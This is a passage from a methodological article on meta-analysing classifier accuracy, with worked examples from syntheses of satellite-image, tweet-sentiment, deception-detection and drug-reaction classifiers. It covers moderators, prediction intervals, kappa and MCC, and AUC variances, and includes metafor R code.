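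Selection by AIC can easily let in useless moderators. A useless moderator with one coefficient lowers the AIC about 16% of the time, so with 14 independent useless moderators, the chance that at least one lowers it is about 91%. The effect of the majority-class share is unlikely to be due to chance, because its coefficient is more than five times its standard error and there was a good reason to expect the effect in advance.

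Klingwort and colleagues also ran a permutation test. They fitted a model with all 14 features to four-fifths of the data, predicted the rest, and measured how much the prediction error increased when they shuffled each feature in turn. Shuffling the majority-class share multiplied the error by 1.47 on average, and no other feature had a clear effect. They appear to have divided the data by result instead of by paper, which weakens the test because results from one paper could be in both parts. The model also needs 23 coefficients and an intercept, which is more than 20 papers can determine if every feature is constant within each paper.

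The other 13 features may still matter. A 2016 review of land-cover classification by Khatami and colleagues found that additional data sources improved accuracy and that the type of algorithm had some effect. Klingwort and colleagues suggest that earlier reviews like this one reached different conclusions because they did not correct for class imbalance. Low power is another possible reason, since 20 papers are enough to detect only large effects of study-level features.

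### Five models for the Twitter sentiment study

Rohde and colleagues coded 12 features and compared five models: one without moderators, one with all of them, and the three with the best AIC, BIC and root mean square error (RMSE, the typical distance between predicted and observed values). The model with the best RMSE was the full model, because RMSE doesn't penalize complexity.

| Model | Coefficients, including the intercept | σ²_B | σ²_W | R²_B | R²_W |
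|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moderators | 1 | 0.020 | 0.008 | | |
| Best BIC | 4 | 0.020 | 0.006 | −1% | 23% |
| Best AIC | 6 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 34% | 23% |
| Full (also best RMSE) | 29 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 33% | 30% |

The BIC model's only predictor is the type of algorithm. Its predicted accuracy is 0.76 for classical methods such as logistic regression and naive Bayes, 0.78 for decision trees and related methods, 0.80 for support vector machines and clustering, and 0.86 for neural networks. The advantage of neural networks is 0.135 on the transformed scale (standard error 0.020) and is nearly the same in the AIC model.

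The BIC model's negative R²_B is expected from a moderator that explains variation within papers, though Rohde and colleagues interpret it as a sign of poor performance. The papers average about ten results each, so when σ²_W falls from 0.008 to 0.006, the amount subtracted from the variance of the paper averages falls from 0.0008 to 0.0006. This raises σ²_B by 0.0002, or 1%.

The AIC model adds the language of the tweets and the number of categories. Accuracy is lower for non-English tweets than for English ones, and lower with 3 or 10 categories than with two. Together these features account for about a third of the between-study variance.

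The published AIC and BIC values appear to come from REML, which is unsuitable for comparing models with different moderators. BIC minus AIC equals the number of parameters times (log n − 2), so readers can calculate n from the published values. For the four models in the table, n is 194, 191, 189 and 166. Each value is 195 minus the model's number of coefficients, which is the n used with REML. The neural-network effect is so large that a maximum-likelihood comparison would almost certainly still support it, but might not support the effects of language and number of categories.

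The full model has more coefficients than there are papers, and it can be fitted only because some features, such as the algorithm, vary within papers. The 95% interval for its intercept runs from −5.2 to 7.4, although the double arcsine scale only runs from 0 to 1.57. According to the documentation of metafor's *rma.mv*, the `dfs = "contain"` option sets the degrees of freedom for a study-level coefficient to the number of studies minus the number of coefficients, which here is 20 − 29 = −9. The published interval extends 12.7 standard errors to each side, which is the multiplier for one degree of freedom, so the program seems to have used 1, the lowest possible value.

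The majority-class share was not significant in the full model, and neither AIC nor BIC selected it. This regression therefore does not support the paper's main warning that class imbalance makes accuracy misleading. The warning is still sound because it follows from the definition of accuracy.

Rohde and colleagues' coding of the majority category's share probably explains much of the discrepancy. They divided the share into five bands plus "Not specified", which requires five coefficients instead of the one needed for a straight line. The AIC penalty for including the share is therefore 10 points instead of 2, and the BIC penalty is about 26 instead of 5. The share also overlaps with the number of categories. With two categories, the majority must make up at least half of the cases, so every dataset in the lowest band (up to 0.40) has three or more categories. Some of the effect of class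 balance may therefore appear as an effect of the number of categories.

The estimates are compatible with a real effect. On the transformed scale, accuracy is 0.16 to 0.20 higher in the three middle bands than in the lowest band. It is lower in the top band (above 0.90) than in the lowest, but the interval for that difference runs from −2.4 to 2.0. A fairer test would use only the papers that report the share, enter it as a number, and include few other moderators.

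Rohde and colleagues also say that accuracies were higher when the tweets had been labelled by a sentiment dictionary rather than by people. The regression provides no evidence for this, because the interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to 2.1. The claim is still plausible, since a classifier can easily learn a dictionary's simple rules.

### Moderators in the deception-detection study

Loconte and colleagues found that class balance clearly affects accuracy. Predicted accuracy rises from 74.4% with balanced data to 77.0% at a majority-class share of 0.60 and 83.6% at 0.90. The overall increase of 9 percentage points is about the same as for the satellite papers. But at a share of 0.90, always choosing the majority class would be 90% accurate, so the typical deception classifier does worse than this trivial rule. Loconte and colleagues conclude that the models "underexploit class imbalance".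 Some teams may have done this on purpose, since a classifier trained to find both truths and lies has to give up some overall accuracy.

A second model adds the source of the data, the quality of the labels, the representation of the text, the type of classifier and the evaluation procedure. The table shows some of its predictions, each averaged over the observed mix of the other moderators:

| Feature | Category | Results | Predicted accuracy |
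|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Cross-validation | 1,758 | 81.1% |
| | Different dataset | 821 | 76.4% |
| Classifier | Statistical models | 1,789 | 79.9% |
| | Transformer-based models | 293 | 83.4% |
| | Large language models | 511 | 78.7% |
| Ground truth | Clear and verifiable | 294 | 82.2% |
| | Clear but not verifiable | 2,673 | 87.9% |
| | Directly inferred | 389 | 77.0% |
| | Indirectly inferred | 297 | 12.8% |

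Individual experiments have found that testing on a different dataset lowers accuracy by more than the 4.7 points in the table. Loconte and colleagues cite work in which classifiers trained on deceptive opinions did no better than chance on deceptive statements about intentions.

The transformer-based models in the table are networks such as BERT, which learn general patterns from large amounts of text. Researchers then usually train them further on labelled true and false statements, whereas the large language models mostly received only instructions, sometimes with a few examples. The 4.7-point gap between the two groups may therefore reflect this extra training rather than the type of model. The 511 results for large language models also come from only 12 reports published by the end of 2025, so they provide little evidence about current models.

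The ground truth, or basis for the labels, is clear and verifiable if, for example, participants describe a video that the researchers can check. It is clear but not verifiable if researchers ask people to lie and cannot check what they say. Directly inferred labels come from plausible indirect evidence, such as the verdict in a trial, and indirectly inferred labels come from weak evidence, such as other people's impressions.

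The predicted accuracy of 12.8% for indirectly inferred labels is not believable, because reversing the classifier's answers would make it right 87.2% of the time. In their main text, Loconte and colleagues attribute the low figure to errors in the labels, but random errors would only pull accuracy towards 50% in balanced data. A better explanation, given in a footnote to their table, is that nearly all results with indirectly inferred labels use naturalistic online data, such as reviews collected from websites, so the model cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the source. The prediction also averages over combinations that hardly exist, such as laboratory experiments with indirectly inferred labels.

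The estimates for ground truth must depend largely on results that share a dataset but have different codes for ground truth, because their published standard errors are only 0.08 to 0.11. The model estimates that datasets differ with a standard deviation of 1.65 on the logit scale, so a comparison between datasets would have a standard error of about 1.65 × √(4/97) = 0.34, even if the 97 datasets were split evenly between two kinds of ground truth. There may be few results that share a dataset but have different codes, and some of the differences in the codes may come from the coders. The model also gives comparisons within a dataset too much weight because it lacks a result-level random effect.

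The rise in the variance between datasets from 0.29 to 2.73 gives an R² of about −840% at that level. Loconte and colleagues instead report that the moderators explain 30% of the total variance. Their measure divides the variance of the model's predictions by the sum of that variance and the remaining heterogeneity. The remaining heterogeneity is 2.73 + 0.40 = 3.13, so 30% implies that the predictions have a variance of about 1.35, more than the original heterogeneity of 0.84. Large predicted differences and large dataset effects in the opposite direction seem to cancel each other out.

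This weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that accuracy depends more on methodological quality than on classifier complexity. The largest effects of methodological quality are those of ground truth and data source, which the model separates least well.

### Comparing algorithms within and between papers

Features of papers are often confounded, which means they occur together and their effects are hard to tell apart. A team that searches satellite images for rare objects may use sharper images, a neural network and only two categories, and its data will have a high majority-class share. If most papers follow this pattern, a regression cannot separate the effects of these features on accuracy.

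A feature that nobody coded may also cause the difference. The predicted accuracy of deception classifiers is 80.5% for online experiments and 62.0% for offline ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that this is because online experiments provide more training data, with a median of 1,031 statements per report against 277 for offline experiments. This is plausible, but the model does not include dataset size.

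Comparisons within a paper avoid most of this confounding. Take four invented papers:

| Paper | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| C (easy tweets) | | 0.92 |
| D (hard tweets) | 0.68 | |

The neural networks have an average accuracy of 0.85 and the decision trees 0.75, a difference of about 11 percentage points before rounding. In each of the two papers that tested both algorithms, the difference was only 4 points. The rest of the difference arises because paper C had easy tweets and paper D had hard ones.

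An ordinary three-level regression mixes the two kinds of comparison in a single coefficient. To separate them, the analyst can split the moderator into the paper's average and each result's deviation from it. If `nn` is 1 for neural networks and 0 for other algorithms, the code is:

```r
dat$share     <- dat$majority - 0.5
dat$nn_mean   <- ave(dat$nn, dat$study)
dat$nn_within <- dat$nn - dat$nn_mean

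reg <- rma.mv(yi, vi, mods = ~ share + nn_mean + nn_within,
              random = ~ 1 | study/result,
              data = dat, test = "t", dfs = "contain")

robust(reg, cluster = study, clubSandwich = TRUE)
```

The coefficient of `nn_within` compares algorithms within papers. The coefficient of `nn_mean` compares papers that use neural networks more often with papers that use them less often, so other differences between those papers can confound it.

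Rohde and colleagues did not separate comparisons within papers from comparisons between papers, but their estimate must come mainly from those within papers. With their variances, comparing ten papers that used only neural networks with ten that used only other algorithms would give a standard error of about 0.064, while the published standard error is 0.020. The advantage of neural networks is therefore among the more reliable moderator results in the three syntheses, though teams may have tuned their neural networks more carefully than the simpler methods.

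Klingwort and colleagues could compare algorithms only between papers. Even with ten papers in each group and an adjustment for class balance, the standard error would be about 0.05, so they could easily have missed an advantage as large as the one in the Twitter papers.

Comparisons within papers can also produce false positives. Fernández-Castilla, López-López and Rubio-Aparicio (2026), in *Meta-regression with categorical moderators and dependent effect sizes*, simulated meta-analyses of 20 and 40 studies with a two-category moderator. For result-level moderators, the ordinary three-level model produced too many false positives. It assumes that the difference between the categories is the same in every study, but in the simulation the difference varied. Robust standard errors corrected this, and combining them with the three-level model gave the best balance between false positives and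 missed effects. For study-level moderators, all methods had low power when one category was much rarer than the other.

The choice of method can change the conclusion. Fernández-Castilla and colleagues estimated how much feedback mattered in a real dataset on students who assess each other's work. A multivariate model gave a difference of 0.41 (p < 0.001), while the three-level model gave 0.22 (p = 0.10). Robust standard errors raised the three-level model's p-value to 0.20.

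Analysts can also let the difference vary between papers by giving it its own random effect. In metafor, the random effects are then `list(~ nn_within | study, ~ 1 | id)` with `struct = "GEN"`. The variance of this effect shows whether neural networks are more accurate by a similar margin on all data or only on some, but estimating it requires many papers that test both kinds of algorithm.

### Chance-corrected measures

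Instead of adjusting for class balance in a regression, researchers could report a measure that already takes chance into account. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p is the overall accuracy and p_e is the accuracy expected by chance. p_e is the sum, over all categories, of the category's share of the true labels times its share of the classifier's answers. Kappa is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose accuracy equals chance. *Predicting building types and functions at transnational scale* (2024) reports kappa alongside accuracy because some types of building are much more common than others.

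For the 200 tweets in the first section, 60% were positive and the classifier called 62% positive, so chance agreement is p_e = 0.60 × 0.62 + 0.40 × 0.38 = 0.524. With an accuracy of 0.80, kappa is 0.276/0.476 = 0.58. Scott's pi is similar, but its chance agreement is based on the average of the true and predicted shares.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, here (0.85 + 0.725)/2 = 0.79. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between true and predicted categories, each coded as 0 or 1.

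Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall for each category, now sorts tweets of which 90% are positive:

| Measure | 60% positive | 90% positive | Always answering "positive" when 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.43 | Undefined, usually set to 0 |

All three alternatives expose the program that always answers "positive". But kappa and MCC also fall sharply for the real classifier, even though it recognises each category as well as before. The example shows that kappa makes different classification problems only partly comparable, whereas *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) argues that subtracting the expected accuracy makes them comparable. A meta-analysis of kappa would still need the majority-class share as a moderator, probably with a negative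 coefficient.

Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) describes MCC as reliable for imbalanced data. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) shows that a classifier tuned to maximise MCC, kappa or the F1 score may ignore a category almost completely when it becomes very rare, and proposes modified versions of these measures. *FILM* (2025) finds that all the common measures it examines, including balanced accuracy, are biased to some degree by the share of the smaller category. Balanced accuracy stays constant in the table because the recalls do, but a classifier trained on imbalanced data often learns to neglect the rare category, which changes the recalls.

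Klingwort and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, MCC or kappa, and preferably several measures adjusted for a benchmark. They also cite Foody (2020), who considers kappa unsuitable for comparing maps. In their conclusion, they also list precision, recall and F1 as normalised measures, but *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) groups all three with accuracy as measures not corrected for chance.

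Kappa, MCC and balanced accuracy all require a confusion matrix or equivalent figures, which most papers do not publish. If a paper reports only the accuracy and the share of each category, a meta-analyst can still calculate (p − p₀)/(1 − p₀), which uses the guessing benchmark p₀ in place of p_e. Its sampling variance is v/(1 − p₀)², where v is the variance of the raw accuracy. With a 90:10 split, 1 − p₀ is 0.18, so the standard error becomes 5.6 times as large, and small test sets give very noisy values. For most existing collections, it is more practical to pool accuracy with the majority-class share and the number of categories as moderators, and to report the predicted accuracy next to the accuracy expected from guessing.

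## What the pooled accuracy predicts for a new study

Klingwort and colleagues estimate an average accuracy of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 0.93. The confidence interval describes how well we know the average of all studies, and it would shrink towards a single point as more papers came in, however much their accuracies differed. A team about to map a new region therefore can't use it to predict its own classifier's accuracy. Even among the 20 papers in the satellite-image study, only six have an average accuracy within the interval. The team needs a prediction interval, which is the range in which the true value of a new study or result is likely to fall.

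### Three intervals from one model

In the three-level model, a new study has the true average μ + u, and a new result from that study has the true value μ + u + w. The analyst knows μ only through an estimate μ̂ with standard error SE. The error in μ̂ is independent of u and w, so the variances add up:

average of all studies: μ̂ ± t × SE

average of a new study: μ̂ ± t × √(SE² + σ²_B)

one new result: μ̂ ± t × √(SE² + σ²_B + σ²_W)

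The satellite-image study has μ̂ = 1.2384, SE = 0.0331, σ²_B = 0.0173 and σ²_W = 0.0099. The 20 studies give 19 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier t is 2.093. The last column shows the limits converted with sin²y, which is close enough to the exact inverse here.

| Quantity | Square root of the variance | Transformed limits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all studies | 0.033 | 1.169 to 1.308 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
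| Average of a new study | 0.136 | 0.955 to 1.522 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| One new result | 0.168 | 0.886 to 1.590 | 0.60 to 1.00 |

More papers would hardly narrow the prediction intervals. Even with unlimited papers and the same variances, the lower limits would rise from 0.67 to 0.69 and from 0.60 to 0.63.

The last interval is for the true accuracy of a new classifier. Its published accuracy also contains sampling error, so the interval for the published accuracy needs v under the square root as well. With 100 test cases, the lower limit falls from 0.60 to 0.59.

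Readers of metafor output should check which prediction interval they have. Pustejovsky (2021), in *prediction intervals in multi-level meta-analysis models*, a message to a mailing list, notes that the package adds all the variance components to the uncertainty of the average. The `predict` command therefore gives the interval for a new result. The interval for a new study takes two more lines:

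```r
half <- qt(0.975, df = 19) * sqrt(res$se^2 + res$sigma2[1])
transf.iarcsin(pmin(coef(res) + c(-half, half), pi/2))
```

### Degrees of freedom and the uncertainty in σ²_B

If the variances were known exactly, the multiplier would be 1.96. Julian Higgins, Simon Thompson and David Spiegelhalter proposed the prediction interval for ordinary random-effects models in 2009 and took the multiplier from a t-distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of studies. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this an ad hoc change to allow for uncertainty in the estimated variance. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues see no convincing theoretical basis for K − 2 in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026). Metafor's manual page, *Predicted Values for 'rma' Objects*, describes the normal distribution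 and the t-distributions with K − 1 and K − 2 degrees of freedom as approximations, none of them correct.

Pustejovsky had found no literature on prediction intervals with several variance components. For classifier papers, K should be the number of studies, as it is for the confidence interval. With 20 papers, using K − 2 degrees of freedom instead of K − 1 changes the lower limits by about 0.001. With five papers and the same variances, the lower limit for a new study would be 0.66 with the normal distribution, 0.54 with four degrees of freedom (K − 1) and 0.48 with three (K − 2).

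The prediction interval for a new study depends more on the estimate of σ²_B than on the multiplier. The rough calculation for the satellite papers gave a range of 0.006 to 0.035 for σ²_B. The interval would be 0.77 to 0.97 at the lower end of that range and 0.55 to 1.00 at the upper end.

A 95% prediction interval contains 95% of true values only on average across many hypothetical meta-analyses. Mátrai and colleagues simulated 3,024 scenarios to see how much coverage varies between individual intervals. In one example with five studies and high heterogeneity, 60% of the intervals from a bootstrap method covered more than 99% of the true values. A few covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to about 95%.

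In the same example, the usual t-based intervals had average coverage close to 95% with about 15 studies. The between-study variance there was 2.5 times the sampling variance of a study. The corresponding ratio for the satellite papers is σ²_B to σ²_W/m, where σ²_W/m is the variance that remains in the average of a paper's m results. This ratio is about 3.4, so the intervals in the table should have reasonable coverage on average, though the coverage of any one interval could be far from the nominal level.

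*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) proposes a method that directly accounts for uncertainty in the between-study variance. The method draws a between-study variance from the values compatible with Cochran's Q, then an average given that variance, and then the true value of a new study. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the new-study values form the interval. In simulations with 4 to 20 studies, its coverage equalled or exceeded that of earlier methods, and the intervals were usually only slightly wider. The method assumes one result per study, but an analyst could apply it to the paper averages by treating σ²_W/m as their sampling variance.

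### The ceiling at a perfect score

The upper limit for a new result is 1.590, slightly above the arcsine scale's maximum of 1.571, so it has to be set to an accuracy of 1. The upper limit for a new study, 1.522, is within the scale and converts to an accuracy of 0.998. That one limit exceeds the maximum is another sign that the assumed normal distribution cannot be right near a perfect score.

Prediction intervals depend more than confidence intervals do on the assumption that true values are normally distributed, because they describe individual true values instead of an average. Mátrai and colleagues note that normality is easy to justify only if the unexplained variation is the sum of many independent factors. In the satellite papers, a single factor, the majority-class share, explains 61% of the between-study variance.

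Their simulations are partly reassuring, since average coverage barely changed when the true effects were skewed or fell into two clusters. But coverage combines misses at both ends of the interval, and users of classifiers care mostly about the lower limit, which can depend heavily on the scale. A rough calculation from the 20 published paper averages, weighted equally, gives a prediction interval of 0.66 to 1.00 on the arcsine scale and 0.53 to 0.99 on the logit scale. The logit stretches the differences between accuracies such as 0.95 and 0.99, which increases the estimated variance. Because the interval is symmetric on the logit scale, a few excellent classifiers therefore also reduce its lower limit. The lowest paper average is 0.69, so the arcsine interval fits these papers better, but 20 papers provide little evidence about rare failures.

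*Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* also stresses that between-study normality is always important for predictions about a new study. Repeating the analysis on a second scale is therefore even more useful for the prediction interval than for the pooled accuracy.

### Why 0.89 is closer to a median than to an average

The model estimates an average, μ, on the transformed scale. Converting μ back to an accuracy gives a different value from the average accuracy, because sin²y flattens out near 1. In the satellite-image study, μ converts to 0.89. A true value one standard deviation above μ converts to an accuracy about 8 percentage points higher, while one a standard deviation below converts to an accuracy about 12 points lower, so the average accuracy is below 0.89.

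The conversion doesn't change the order of the accuracies, however. Half of the true values lie above μ on the transformed scale, and practically the same half lie above sin²μ after conversion, so 0.89 estimates the median true accuracy. *back transformations in random effects meta analysis* explains this for nonlinear transformations in general.

The average accuracy has a simple formula on the arcsine scale. Let θ be a true value with mean μ and variance τ² = σ²_B + σ²_W. Since sin²θ = ½(1 − cos 2θ), we need only the average of cos 2θ, which for a normal distribution is e^(−2τ²) cos 2μ. This gives

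average accuracy = ½(1 − e^(−2τ²) cos 2μ)

With μ = 1.2384 and τ² = 0.0272, cos 2μ is −0.787 and e^(−2τ²) is 0.947, so the average accuracy is ½(1 + 0.947 × 0.787) = 0.87. Cutting off the normal distribution at π/2 also gives 0.87. Without heterogeneity, the exponential would be 1 and the average would be sin²μ, or 0.89.

The average accuracy is two points below the median, which means an error rate of 13% instead of 11%. The average is the right figure for adding up errors over many projects. The median is fine for describing a typical classifier, as long as the report calls it a median. The average also depends directly on the estimated variances. If σ²_B were anywhere from 0.006 to 0.035, the average accuracy would be between 0.86 and 0.88.

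The same calculations are possible for the other two syntheses:

| | Satellite-image study | Twitter sentiment study | Deception-detection study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy, converted back | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Average accuracy under the model | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Prediction interval, new study | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.97 | 0.32 to 0.95 |
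| Prediction interval, new result | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.47 to 0.99 | No separate estimate |

For deception detection, the figures apply to balanced data, and a new study means a new report on a new dataset. The model has no result-level effect, so it does not distinguish a new result from a new study. The prediction interval's lower limit is 0.32, which is below the chance accuracy of 0.50. Under the fitted normal distribution, about 12% of true accuracies would be below chance. That is hard to believe for classifiers trained to beat chance, so the normal distribution fits badly at the lower end.

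### Which population the average describes

Metafor's manual page defines μ as the average outcome in a "hypothetical population of studies" from which the included studies are a random selection. Most meta-analysts don't draw a random sample. The Twitter and deception-detection studies, for example, used every suitable paper found through searching and screening. Their populations consist of papers that researchers might have written under similar conditions.

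Klingwort and colleagues drew a random sample, so their population is partly real. It consists of the papers that match their search terms, classify images and report overall accuracy in enough detail. But this population depends on how the search is worded. Adding the abbreviations "ML" and "SDGs" would have raised the number of papers found in the ScienceDirect database from 606 to 1,064, though many of the additional papers were irrelevant.

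Even a random sample of papers is not a random sample of the tasks users face, because researchers choose tasks for which they can get images and labels, and they publish many papers on some topics and none on others. All 20 satellite teams also split their labelled data at random, so their test cases came from the same collections as their training cases. The prediction interval therefore applies to the accuracy another team would find with a similar split, and a map of a different country could be much less accurate.

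*A pluralistic framework for measuring, interpreting and decomposing heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (Yang, Noble and colleagues, 2025) argues that an average generalizes to new contexts only if the analysis accounts for the features that change the effect and little heterogeneity remains. In the 512 ecology and evolution meta-analyses it examined, the variation in true effects was typically almost twice as large as the average effect.

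Moderators can make the prediction apply to a more specific population of studies. In the satellite-image study, the model that includes majority-class share as a moderator has a σ²_B of only 0.0068. Its prediction interval for a new study is about 0.72 to 0.96 at a share of 0.50, and about 0.86 to 1.00 at a share of 0.90. A team that knows its class balance can use these intervals instead of the general one from 0.67 to 1.00.

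### Reporting an average or only the spread

The best argument for pooling is that some people need an average. Suppose an agency funds 50 new mapping projects, each with one classifier. If the projects resemble those in the 20 papers, their average accuracy will probably be between 0.82 and 0.92, even though a single project could fall anywhere from 0.60 to 1.00. The pooled value is also a reasonable guess for a new project when nothing else is known about it. If a review gives no average, readers may calculate one themselves, probably by weighting every result equally.

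Defenders of pooling add that a wide prediction interval doesn't invalidate the average. *Authors’ Reply to “Comment on: Effects of the FIFA 11+ Program on Physical Fitness”* made this argument after critics calculated very wide prediction intervals for the effects of a football warm-up programme. It said the intervals reflected variation across contexts and not the absence of an effect. This is correct about the average, but a coach with one team may see an effect far from that average.

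One argument for reporting only the spread is that a person with one project needs to know how far their accuracy could fall from the average. Noma and Schwarzer write that a single average gives limited information when heterogeneity is substantial. Readers may also compare a headline figure of 0.89 with figures from other fields, although class balance and the number of categories could explain the difference.

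*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* recommends reporting the proportion of comparable studies expected to pass a meaningful threshold. For the satellite papers, the fitted distribution of study averages gives these proportions:

| Average accuracy of at least | Expected share of studies | Observed papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 84% | 17 of 20 |
| 0.90 | 47% | 9 of 20 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 6 of 20 |

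For a team that needs an accuracy of 0.90, the middle row is more useful than the pooled value because it shows that slightly fewer than half of such studies reach that level. The proportions are also estimates, and they depend on assuming a normal distribution, which seems to fit less well at the highest accuracies.

*Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of research on breathlessness, gives no pooled proportion when the prediction interval is wider than 10 percentage points. None of the three classifier syntheses would meet this limit. The satellite papers would meet it only if σ²_B fell to about a tenth of its estimated value. A fixed width is also a poor criterion for classifiers, because an accuracy interval from 0.89 to 0.99 would pass even though the error rate at the lower end is eleven times that at the upper end.

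For most collections, a report should give the average with both prediction intervals, and give the intervals equal prominence. It should omit the pooled accuracy if the papers' tasks differ greatly in number of categories or in class shares and the papers report too little to adjust for this. It should also omit it if the accuracies form two separate clusters, because the average could then fall between them, where there are few classifiers. With only three or four papers, σ²_B is so uncertain that a table of the individual accuracies is more useful than any of the intervals.

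## Pooling AUC, sensitivity and specificity

Medical researchers often judge a classifier by its AUC, or by its sensitivity and specificity, instead of its overall accuracy. The three-level model can pool these measures too, but AUC needs its own formula for the sampling variance, and sensitivity and specificity should be pooled jointly.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers give each case a score, such as an estimated probability of disease, and label the case positive if the score is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, they label more cases positive, which raises sensitivity (the recall for positive cases) and lowers specificity (the recall for negative cases).

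The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under this curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three ill patients have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four healthy people have scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ill person has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of one ill and one healthy person, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Papers on predicting the course of a disease often call the AUC the c-statistic.

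Class imbalance does not inflate the AUC as it inflates accuracy. A classifier that gives every case the same score has an AUC of 0.5 even if 90% of the cases are negative. But the AUC doesn't measure how well the classifier works at the threshold a doctor would use. It also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are correct, because it depends only on how the cases are ranked, and doubling every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

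### The variance of an AUC

The 12 pairs in the example are not 12 independent observations, because each person appears in several pairs. The binomial formula p(1 − p)/n therefore doesn't apply. A common approximation, published by James Hanley and Barbara McNeil in 1982, uses the numbers of positive cases (n₁) and negative cases (n₀). For an AUC of A, it can be written as

variance of A ≈ A(1 − A) × [1 + (n₁ − 1)(1 − A)/(2 − A) + (n₀ − 1)A/(1 + A)] / (n₁n₀)

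The effect size is the logit, log(A/(1 − A)), as for proportions. By the delta method, its standard error is the standard error of A divided by A(1 − A).

*A framework for meta-analysis of prediction model studies* (Debray, Damen and colleagues, 2017) uses a variant by Robert Newcombe that replaces both n₁ − 1 and n₀ − 1 with their average. Its example is a study that tested a risk score in 933 heart-surgery patients, 90 of whom died, and reported a c-statistic of 0.67 without a standard error. The logit of 0.67 is 0.708, and its standard error is 0.134 with Newcombe's variant and 0.147 with the original formula.

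If half of the 933 patients had died, the standard error would be only 0.079. An AUC is imprecise when there are few positive or few negative cases, so the extraction table needs a separate column for each count.

If the paper reports a confidence interval, the analyst should use it rather than an approximation. The standard error is the difference between the logits of the two limits, divided by 2 × 1.96. For an interval from 0.74 to 0.85, it is (1.735 − 1.046)/3.92 = 0.176. Many papers report the standard deviation of the AUC across cross-validation folds. This is not a standard error, and Alizadehasl, Abdi Bastami and colleagues (2026) did not use it as one in *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*.

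Standard errors are often missing. Only seven of the 15 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of machine learning-based prediction models for readmission risk* gave confidence intervals. Some reviewers estimate the missing standard errors by treating the AUC as a simple proportion. *Predictive models for post-ERCP pancreatitis*, a review of models for a complication of endoscopy, bases the standard error on AUC × (1 − AUC)/n. For the heart-surgery patients, this binomial formula would give a standard error of 0.015 on the AUC scale, about half of the 0.030 from Newcombe's variant. The plan in *Early predictive value of prediction models for mortality* was to use the double arcsine transformation, which also assumes a binomial proportion, if many c-statistics were 0% or 100%.

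The logit has better support. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* simulated 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each, so sampling error was negligible and the spread of the true c-statistics was visible. The c-statistics were often skewed, especially when predictor effects varied widely between studies, but their logits were much closer to a normal distribution.

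### Thirty AUCs for adverse drug reactions

Cappello, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models for adverse drug reaction prediction*, reviewed classifiers that predict harmful side effects of medicines. They pooled 30 AUCs from nine studies, including ten from one study and seven from another.

| | Three-level model | Two-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All 30 AUCs | Median AUC of each of the 9 studies |
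| Pooled AUC | 0.841 | 0.832 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.789 to 0.883 | 0.788 to 0.869 |
| Between-study variance (logit scale) | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Within-study variance (logit scale) | 0.23 | Not estimated |

Adding the third level changed the pooled AUC by less than one percentage point and slightly widened its interval. It mainly added an estimate of the within-study variance. This comparison does not show the effect of ignoring dependence, because the two-level model used only one AUC per study. If Cappello and colleagues had treated all 30 AUCs as independent, with the same total variance, the standard error would have been about 0.12 instead of 0.18.

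Two of the nine studies did not report the size of their test sets, so the reviewers used the median size of the others. Halving or doubling the imputed sizes left the pooled AUC between 0.836 and 0.846. The guess mattered little because the true AUCs varied by much more than the sampling error, not because the model had a third level.

The choice of meta-analytic model mattered more for comparing algorithms. All seven support vector machines came from one study, and ten of the 14 neural networks came from another. A test that treated the AUCs as independent favored neural networks over support vector machines (p = 0.001). In the three-level model, neural networks had an advantage of 0.31 over traditional methods on the logit scale, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.70.

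No statistical model could fix the comparison between classifiers that used information on which proteins a drug acts on and those that didn't, because all ten that didn't came from the same study. Those ten had higher AUCs on average. Cappello and colleagues left that study out, obtained a coefficient of −0.22 (−1.59 to 1.14), and concluded that the effect had disappeared. But by their own coding, all 20 remaining classifiers used protein information, so there was nothing left to compare them with.

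Some of the published statistics are also hard to reconcile. The two-level model's Q of 107.4 and I² of 90.7% are consistent only if there were 11 studies instead of nine. The AUCs listed in the review vary more between studies, and less within them, than the two published variances imply. A rough calculation from those AUCs gives variances of about 0.5 between studies and 0.1 within them. The pooled AUC would then be about 0.85, but with a t-distribution its interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.91.

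### Predicting high blood pressure

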